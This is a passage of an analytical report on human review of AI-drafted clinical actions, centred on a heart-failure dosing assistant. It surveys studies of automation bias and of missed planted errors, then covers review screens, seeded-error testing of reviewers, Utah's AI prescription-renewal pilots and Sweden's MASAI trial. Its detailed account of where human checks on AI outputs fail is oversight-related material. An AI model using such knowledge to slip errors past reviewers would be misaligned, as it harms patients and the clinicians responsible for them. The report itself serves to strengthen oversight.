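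That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping one group. The trial does not show that doctors with a faulty AI do worse than doctors with none. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording each doctor's own answer first. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer of a system called CORA with links to its sources, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, and doctors abandoned the right answer in 17 of these (35%).

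Few studies have tested people who edit a finished draft, which is closer to what the heart-failure doctors do. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a blank normal template or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Drafts cut the median time from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 from the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging but weak, because it comes from 59 reports and the screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which would direct a reader to an invented finding but not to a missing one. Four of the researchers also work for a radiology AI company.

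People catch more errors when that is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and more junior readers caught 80.0%. At those rates, readers would miss one or two of the assistant's eight weekly errors. They would probably miss more in a busy clinic, where doctors sign drafts between patients and many of the errors can't be seen by reading the draft.

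### Why an agent's work is harder to check

Most of these experiments gave the reviewer one image or a page of text, whereas the assistant's proposed dose is based on an X-ray, clinic notes, tables of results and about 12 tool calls. Reviewers will probably catch fewer errors when they have this much to check, but researchers have measured only some of the effects.

The best evidence concerns findings that the AI misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British health service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer.

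AI-written text also leaves things out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians rated 84% of AI summaries highly for accuracy but scored 45% negatively for leaving out relevant information. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* compared AI-written reports on heart angiograms with reports by the doctors who performed the procedure. Invented findings were about equally common in both. But readers judged 24% of the AI reports unacceptable, almost always because the AI had missed a serious narrowing, compared with 12% of the doctors' reports.

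These readers noticed the omissions because they had the record or the images and a form with a question about completeness. A doctor signing orders has no such form. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from conversations, suggests that omissions may be hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. This is plausibly true of the assistant's drafts too. If a search misses the newest kidney result, a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, the draft might read "creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, stable", and nothing in that sentence would prompt a doctor to look for the newer result in the laboratory system.

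If a doctor needs 20 seconds to find and read the source behind each tool call, checking a case with 12 calls takes four minutes. At 400 cases a week, that adds up to about 27 hours, compared with a little over three hours if the doctor signs each case after a 30-second look. No experiment has shown how many sources doctors open under that pressure. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected less routine administration but more monitoring and verification. They were describing future systems, since few of them could have worked with one.

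A reviewer who did not gather the data also lacks the context that comes from gathering it. A doctor who looks up three weights may notice that the latest is two months old, which someone who reads only "weight up 3 kg" cannot see. Sánchez proposes a related explanation for why AI helps more in some tasks than others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis means redoing much of the reasoning. The trial results are consistent with this explanation, but none of the trials tested it.

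Doctors probably also pay less attention when errors are rare, since decades of research on other kinds of automation have found that people monitor reliable systems less closely. If ten doctors share the assistant's 400 weekly drafts and 2% contain a serious error, each doctor signs 40 drafts a week and encounters a serious error about once every nine days. Error rates in the experiments were far higher, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms and three wrong recommendations in six written cases. No experiment varied the error rate to measure its effect on vigilance, so it is unknown how much worse doctors would do at 2%.

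### Evidence from programmers

There appears to be no published experiment in which clinicians look for an error in an agent's trace. The closest substitute is a programming study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people, mostly intermediate programmers, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, the code passed the checks but had a silent fault, such as ignoring refunds in billing. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

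Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also identified the stages at which checking failed. The right-hand column applies these stages to the heart-failure assistant by analogy only.

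| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 | What a heart-failure doctor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 | Read the draft and its explanation |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | Ask whether the kidney result is current |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 | Open the laboratory system and find a newer result |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | Realise that the dose rests on the old result |
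| Fixed it | 26 | Change the dose |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes. The largest loss was 25 tasks in which participants checked something, but nothing relevant to the fault. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, which would have looked diligent to an observer. Logs showing that a doctor opened the trace can mislead in the same way, because a doctor can scroll through 12 successful tool calls without checking for the relevant error.

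Participants who recognised a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The heart-failure clinic's weekly audit allows about ten minutes for each draft it reviews, but it covers only 50 of the 400.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be due to chance.

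Doctors reviewing drug orders could do better than these programmers, because they know their field and a patient may suffer if they are careless. Some participants admitted to making less effort because nothing was at stake. Doctors could also do worse, because they can't test a dose the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works. The material reviewed was also different, since participants saw code and the agent's replies, not a log of searches and results. These differences make the 39% figure unsuitable for estimating how well clinicians catch errors. The finding that people felt sure while checking the wrong things is more likely to apply to clinicians.

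### When review worked

Google's researchers got much better results with a system designed around review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the company's AMIE system that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. The system drafts a structured note, a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor edits these drafts, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the final decisions were better when the AI had done the interview and drafts than when early-career doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants had done them under the same restrictions. Reviewing the AI's work also took less time than full consultations had in earlier studies.

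Several things made that review easier than reviewing the heart-failure assistant. All the evidence was in one conversation, and the screen, which ten doctors had helped design, showed the full transcript beside the note. The reviewers had at least five years' experience and had supervised other staff. If a draft was flawed, they could also ask for a follow-up consultation instead of accepting it or starting again.

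Vedadi and colleagues did not plant errors, so their results show that good drafts led to good decisions, but not how often doctors would catch a bad draft. Their paper includes a real draft note from the study that fails to mention that the patient might need hospital care. They also say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because the comparison groups had to work in an unfamiliar way.

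*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), close to the heart-failure assistant's assumed rate. Pathologists did worse with the AI than without it in 32 readings, and 12 of these met the study's strict definition of adopting the AI's error. So about one in ten AI errors made a pathologist's reading worse in this way, far fewer than the mammography experiment would suggest. One reason may be that some real AI errors occur in hard cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The patient still gets a wrong diagnosis in such a case, but it doesn't count as harm from the AI.

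People sometimes trust AI less than they trust colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. However, the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%). In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

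Other studies report gains in average quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports wrote better-rated reports than those who started from scratch (mean scores of 4.36 and 4.12). In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The Swedish result is by far the strongest evidence in this field. But average quality can rise even when people miss most of the AI's errors, if those errors are rare enough. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors became more accurate overall but also abandoned some correct answers because of the AI.

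Review can also remove most errors when the reviewer knows what the text should say. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note knows what was said, but one who receives an agent's summary may never have read the underlying record.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations, which designers often hope will expose bad recommendations, have had mixed results. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

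A larger experiment had more favourable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description.

| What the radiologist saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
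|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to detect errors. Their data support this when the alternative is a list of five diagnoses, which seems to have drawn radiologists towards the AI's first choice. There is little support when the alternative is a diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both groups. Part of the gain came from the model's own accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. Step-by-step reasoning remained ahead after a statistical adjustment for such differences, but the format made no significant difference in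 the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. The model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so all the percentages for wrong advice are based on very few cases.

Source links can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each linked source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Apparent support may not have caused the switching, since a doctor who was already unsure may have been quicker both to see support and to switch. Every answer came with links,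 so the study also can't show whether links are better than none.

The finding is a concern for anyone relying on links to keep the heart-failure assistant safe. If the assistant uses last month's kidney result, the link will open a real laboratory report that matches the number in the draft. The link helps only if the doctor also sees the date and whether a newer result exists.

*Confidence displays* showed promise in one trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It used the same basic design as the 2025 trial in Pakistan. Doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the 72 doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6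 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14 points lost to bad advice in the earlier trial, although the doctors and models differed. It is unclear which of the two cues helped. More importantly, the light may not turn red for a real error. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but miss one that a language model makes by itself because they make the same errors. A green light could then appear on a wrong dose, which could do more harm than showing no light.

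Research outside medicine suggests that requiring people to make an independent judgement before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. There is less clinical evidence. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors had to commit to an answer first but still abandoned a correct one in 35% of the decisions where CORA was wrong. They might have done so more often without that step, but the study had no comparison group. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

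Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues point to research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but had little effect once doctors had formed a hypothesis. For the heart-failure assistant, working out the dose first would also take up most of the time the draft was meant to save.

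In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Feedback on specific mistakes looks more useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the next three. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. They had also learned that the tasks contained traps, which a doctor in an ordinary clinic has less reason to suspect.

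### Loss of skill

Doctors can recognise a wrong dose only if they can still work out the right one. The main evidence that AI use erodes such skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

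Sánchez calls this an early signal, which seems right. The study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Nobody has shown the same effect for drug dosing. A heart-failure clinic could check for it by having its doctors occasionally work out a few doses without the assistant.

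### What override and edit rates measure

Hospitals rarely know how many AI errors their doctors catch, so they tend to rely on the software's records of how often doctors reject or change its output. An *override rate* is the share of recommendations that a doctor rejects, and an *edit rate* is the share of drafts that a doctor changes. Neither rate measures accuracy, because neither separates corrections of errors from changes of taste. The following figures are invented for two clinics that each use the heart-failure assistant for 400 cases.

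| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rewritten | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Serious errors corrected | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Sound drafts rewritten | 33 of 392 | 39 of 392 |

Both clinics would pass the monitoring plan's check on rewrites, which raises an alarm when doctors rewrite more than 15% or less than 3% of drafts. Yet Clinic B's doctors catch hardly more errors than they would by picking 40 drafts at random.

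How much clinicians edit AI drafts depends heavily on style and length. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages in which AI drafts ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. A doctor can cut much of a draft like this and still miss a wrong dose. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those who used AI to write notes found errors in 10% to 30% of those notes, while 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, though some of those corrections were probably to wording.

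Some hospitals and researchers measure *edit distance*, the amount of text that a reviewer changes. This measure can be especially misleading for orders. Changing "80 mg" to "40 mg" alters one character and may prevent kidney damage, while rewording a greeting can alter dozens of characters.

A low rewrite rate can mean that the AI's drafts are good or that clinicians are reading them carelessly. A rising rate is just as hard to interpret, because the drafts may have gotten worse or a more careful doctor may have started.

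To measure how well its doctors review AI drafts, a clinic needs to know what share of faulty drafts they correct and what share of sound drafts they leave alone or change harmlessly. The weekly audit can supply both figures if the auditors judge each original draft without seeing what the doctor did, and then compare it with the signed order. But a weekly random sample of 50 drafts contains only about one serious error. A year of audits would yield about 52, enough to estimate the doctors' combined catch rate to within 14 percentage points if the true rate is near half. Divided among ten doctors, that is about five errors each, too few to judge any one doctor. Practice cases with planted errors would give an answer much sooner, though doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual.

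## Deciding what people review and when

The heart-failure assistant makes about 4,800 tool calls and drafts 400 orders a week. Doctors cannot approve every step, and most steps don't need their approval. For each kind of action, the clinic has to decide whether a person reviews every case beforehand, reviews every case afterwards, or audits a sample.

### A rule for each action

The choice should depend on how badly a wrong action could hurt the patient, whether staff can undo it, how much time they have, and whether a reviewer could tell that it was wrong. FDA's risk grid covers severity but has no axis for the other three. A hospital can apply them in this order:

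1. If a wrong action could not seriously harm anyone, or could do so only through a later action that a person reviews, audit a sample.
2. If it could, estimate how long staff would take to notice and undo it. If that is well within the time before harm begins, let the action go ahead and review every case by a fixed deadline.
3. Otherwise, require approval first.
4. Wherever a person reviews, check that this person could recognise a wrong action with the time and information available. If not, improve the screen, narrow what the AI may do, or have a clinician decide without it.

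Suppose a later version of the assistant could order blood tests and change doses itself. The hospital might sort its actions like this.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Time to undo it | Can a reviewer tell? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Wrong evidence for the dose; a privacy breach if the record is another patient's | None for a breach | Yes, from the trace | Sampled audit, plus an automatic identity check on every call |
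| Drafting a note | A false statement that later notes repeat | Short, because notes get copied | Partly; the doctor knows what the patient said, but not what a search missed | Before the note enters the record |
| Ordering a blood test | Little if the test is unnecessary; a missed kidney injury if the assistant fails to order it | Usually days | Yes, from the date of the last test | After action, by the end of the day |
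| Changing a dose | Kidney injury, or fluid left untreated | Until the pharmacy dispenses it | Only with current results on the screen | Before action |

If the review queue held only completed actions, a nurse would never see that the assistant had failed to order a blood test. The daily list therefore has to include every patient whose case the assistant handled, whether or not it ordered a test. It also has to include doses that the assistant left unchanged.

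When people review the AI's actions afterward, the hospital also needs to know whether the review deadline is early enough to correct mistakes in time. Poursoltan and colleagues list time to correction among the measures to collect. If nurses usually cancel a mistaken test after the patient has given blood, the review comes too late to be worth doing.

### What 20 hours of review achieve

At three minutes a case, reviewing 400 cases takes 20 hours a week, or two hours for each of ten doctors. If the doctors catch 60% of serious errors, they stop about five of the eight each week. The other three or so reach patients, or about 166 a year. Nobody has measured how the catch rate for a product like this depends on the time spent per case, so the rates in the table are assumptions for illustration.

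| Minutes per case | Hours a week | Errors caught | Errors stopped each week | Errors that get through each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 40% | 3.2 | 250 |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 4.8 | 166 |
| 6 | 40 | 75% | 6.0 | 104 |

On these assumptions, going from one minute to three takes about 8 more hours of review for each additional error stopped, and going from three to six takes about 17. Extra time may also achieve nothing. If a doctor misses an error because the newest kidney result isn't on the screen, looking at the same screen for six minutes won't help.

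Doctors could probably stop more errors in the same 20 hours by spending longer on riskier cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example of sampling by risk, that 100 cases with falling kidney function or a large dose change contain six of the eight errors. Doctors could spend six minutes on each of those and two on each of the other 300. If they caught 75% of errors in the first group and 50% in the second, they would stop 5.5 errors a week instead of 4.8.

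A second reader doubles the reviewing time, adding 20 hours. If each reader catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss a given error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Together they stop 6.7 of the eight errors, 1.9 more than one reader would.

But their misses are probably related. Suppose five of the eight errors are visible on the screen and three are not, and each reader catches 96% of the visible ones and none of the rest. Each reader alone still catches 60%, or 4.8 errors, and two readers together catch 4.99. The second reader adds almost nothing because both see the same incomplete evidence. A pharmacist who opens the laboratory system and works out the dose from the data there adds more than a second cardiologist who reads the same draft.

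### Oversight of cases and oversight of the system

Even a doctor who catches a wrong dose corrects it for only one patient. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar, separate this work from the work of fixing the system. They describe at least three layers of oversight:

- *real-time oversight*, in which people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs;
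- *systemic oversight*, in which people look across many cases and retrain, redesign or reorganise;
- *compliance oversight*, in which people enforce laws and contracts.

At the heart-failure clinic, the signing doctors do the first job. The lead cardiologist and the record-system engineer do the second, using the weekly audit and the traces. A compliance officer holds the supplier to its contract. Gaube and colleagues insist that someone assign these roles deliberately. This matters most for the second job, because each signing doctor sees too few drafts to notice a pattern.

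The framework also distinguishes three levels of effectiveness. The lowest is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person recognises a bad output and overrides it. The most demanding is *synergy*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so the person must also avoid changing good outputs. If the clinic's doctors wrongly changed 1% of the 392 sound drafts, they would make about four bad changes a week while stopping about five serious errors. Many of the bad changes would be minor, but a clinic that counts only the errors stopped will overstate what its review achieves.

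### What the review screen should show

A doctor with three minutes to review a draft can't open all 12 of its sources, so the screen has to show the few facts needed to choose the dose. The example below uses the earlier patient, whose creatinine rose from 1.2 to 1.9 mg/dL while the assistant proposed a higher dose. Its values and dates are invented.

| Part of the screen | What the doctor would see |
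|---|---|
| Proposed action | Furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg once a day, replacing the order of 2 April |
| Decisive evidence | Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL on 10 May and 1.2 on 2 April (hospital laboratory); weight 84 kg on 12 May and 81 kg on 2 April (clinic scales) |
| Conflicts | The draft used a creatinine of 1.2, but a newer result exists; the X-ray suggests fluid, but the clinic note records clear lungs |
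| Not checked | The interaction checker ran on the medicine list from 2 April; the search for an earlier X-ray failed |

The source of these values matters more than the layout. If the screen displays only what the assistant retrieved, it will show 1.2 as the latest creatinine, and the doctor will see a consistent case for the wrong dose. Ordinary software should fetch the decisive values directly from the record with a fixed query and compare them with the values in the trace. It should also build the list of unchecked items by comparing the required steps with the logged ones, because a model is an unreliable source for what it failed to check.

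The approval screen should require a deliberate action for each patient, with no way to sign 20 drafts at once. It should also offer a choice besides signing and rejecting, such as asking for a new blood test or passing the case to a colleague. Otherwise, a doctor who doubts a draft late in the clinic will tend to sign it. For the riskiest cases, the screen could hide the proposed dose until the doctor has entered one, although there is little clinical evidence that this helps.

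### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The weekly audit finds too few real errors to measure any one doctor's catch rate. In a *seeded-error test*, the hospital mixes drafts it knows are wrong with real ones and counts how many of the wrong drafts the doctors catch. Airport security services have long tested baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If each of the ten doctors received one seeded draft a week, the clinic would have 130 results in three months, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. After a year it would have 52 results for each doctor, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Reviewing the seeded drafts would take the doctors a combined half an hour a week.

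The planted errors should come from faults that audits have already found, such as an old kidney result or a weight in the wrong units, because invented errors are likely to be easier to spot. The test should also include some sound drafts with unusual but correct doses. Otherwise, a doctor who rejects everything odd would get a perfect score.

A seeded draft must never become a real order, so the test should use fictitious patients or copies of closed cases, and the ordering system should reject any order under those identifiers, even if a doctor approves it. Putting a false dose into a current patient's record is unacceptable even with this block, because another nurse or doctor might act on it. The clinic should also suspend testing when the queue is long, because test cases make real patients wait longer.

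Doctors may also start to treat real errors as tests. Each doctor sees about 0.8 real serious errors a week, so adding one seeded draft a week makes more than half of the serious errors they see fake. The software should reveal a test as soon as the doctor has decided, and staff should follow up everything else as real. The tests also raise the error rate doctors see from 2% to over 4%. This may keep them more alert, which is good for patients, but the measured catch rate will then overstate their performance if the tests stop.

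Doctors should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not when. The fairest first use of the results is to fix the screen, since disciplining individual doctors won't solve the problem if most of them miss an old kidney result. The plan should also state what happens if doctors as a group catch too few of the seeded errors. For instance, if they catch fewer than 80% in patients with falling kidney function, the clinic could stop using drafts for those patients and have doctors set the dose themselves.

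### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's programme with Doctronic moves in stages from human review before the AI acts to audits of a sample of cases. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has signatures from October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lets the AI renew prescriptions for 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time.

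| Phase | Cases | Review by Doctronic's physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | From then on | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of outcomes |

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic must log every decision and report monthly to the state how often its physicians agree with the AI.

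Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Under the agreement, the phase ends after 250 patients in total. Medical Economics (2026) instead describes 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Deseret News (2026) reports nine classes, which would make 2,250 renewals. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so if the 250 applies to each class, at most two classes could have reached it by then.

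The stricter version is still weak for the riskiest drugs. Furosemide, the diuretic in the heart-failure example, is in the same cardiovascular class as atorvastatin, a common and much safer cholesterol drug. Physicians could therefore approve 250 cardiovascular renewals and see hardly any for furosemide. The third phase could also miss rare unsafe renewals. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were unsafe (an invented rate), a 5% sample would include none of them in 77% of months.

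The agreement also lists measures for each phase but sets no pass marks for them. Utah did better in a later pilot with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires that system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would meet the first threshold by chance about 13% of the time, but would almost never meet the second.

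Even these gates depend on how carefully the physicians review the AI's decisions. The AI has already made each decision when they judge it, and each one they approve counts as evidence that the AI is safe, so a programme could pass because its reviewers were careless. Inserting a few deliberate errors in the first phase would expose careless review.

The results so far are mixed. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It said that the disagreements between the AI and its physicians carried minor-to-moderate risk at most, and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. But Nonalgorithmic reports later figures in which 13 of the renewals that physicians had reviewed raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The number of renewals reviewed is missing, so the rate among them can't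 be calculated. Those 13 are 0.6% of all requests through September but more than 2% of those the AI completed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

The most serious criticism concerns which data the AI can access. Some drugs on the list, including furosemide, need blood tests for safe use, and the agreement has the AI ask patients whether they have had the appropriate tests. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system sees laboratory results or doctors' notes, and warned that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's existing record a condition of the pilot, and compared the AI's position with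 that of doctors, who often have little information when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair for an allergy tablet, but for furosemide it mainly shows that the usual practice is poor too.

Review after action suits many of Utah's renewals by the four tests above. The patient already takes the drug, and a physician who finds a problem the next day can usually still act. But a physician who sees only the patient's answers can't verify a furosemide renewal before or after it takes effect. Renewals of drugs like furosemide should wait for a recent kidney result in every phase of the programme.

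In October, Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review. A first prescription is a harder case than a renewal because nobody has yet seen how the patient tolerates the drug. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello considers most of Doctronic's medicines low risk but warns of this kind of scope creep.

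### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, tested a different way to limit human review, using an AI score to decide whether a second radiologist read a mammogram. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists in this group also saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

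| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Interval cancers* are cancers found between a clear screen and the next one, so they are the best available count of what the readers missed. They take about two years to appear, and the trial's results for them came out only in January 2026. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, with no sign that they missed more cancers. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from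 the marks.

The heart-failure clinic could use the same idea to add a second reader for only the 100 riskiest cases, which would take 5 more hours a week. If each reader caught 60% of errors and they missed errors independently, the clinic would catch 6.2 of the eight errors in 25 hours of work. Having two readers for every case would catch 6.7 but take 40 hours.

However, the clinic has no score backed by evidence comparable to MASAI's. The assistant also should not rate its own cases, because if it used an old creatinine of 1.2, it would probably also rate the patient's kidneys as stable and send the case to a single reader. The risk rule should use values that other software fetches from the record. The Swedish radiologists also saw the whole mammogram, so a low score did not remove any evidence they needed.

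### Whether a person should approve every action

Doctors' organisations mostly want a physician to approve each prescription. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because side effects, interactions and the patient's condition may have changed. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The American College of Physicians also opposes renewals without a physician's review at the time, and says that high rates of agreement do not by themselves show that the AI is safe to work alone.

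Supporters of more autonomy reply that approval is often a formality already. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argues that clinicians commonly renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose professions gained acceptance through supervised practice. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. The comparison with nurse practitioners is weaker than it looks because a new foundation model can make 1,250 supervised cases out of date, whereas a nurse practitioner's skills do not change so abruptly. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, wants common standards for readiness, with the risks measured before deployment.

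Other critics of approval, including Gaube and colleagues, warn that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The risk of greater blame gives doctors a reason to follow the software even when they disagree with it.

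The false-assurance argument is a sound criticism of rushed approval, but it does not justify removing approval from dangerous actions. At a catch rate of 60%, the heart-failure doctors stop about 250 of the 416 serious errors that would otherwise take effect each year. The argument is much stronger against requiring approval for everything. Approving 400 blood-test orders a week at 30 seconds each would take more than three of the doctors' 20 hours and leave two and a half minutes for each dose.

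Utah may write part of this argument into law. A draft bill that the state published on 24 November 2026 would require "meaningful review", in which a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient and has the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five arrangements that would not count:

- spot checks on some of the outputs;
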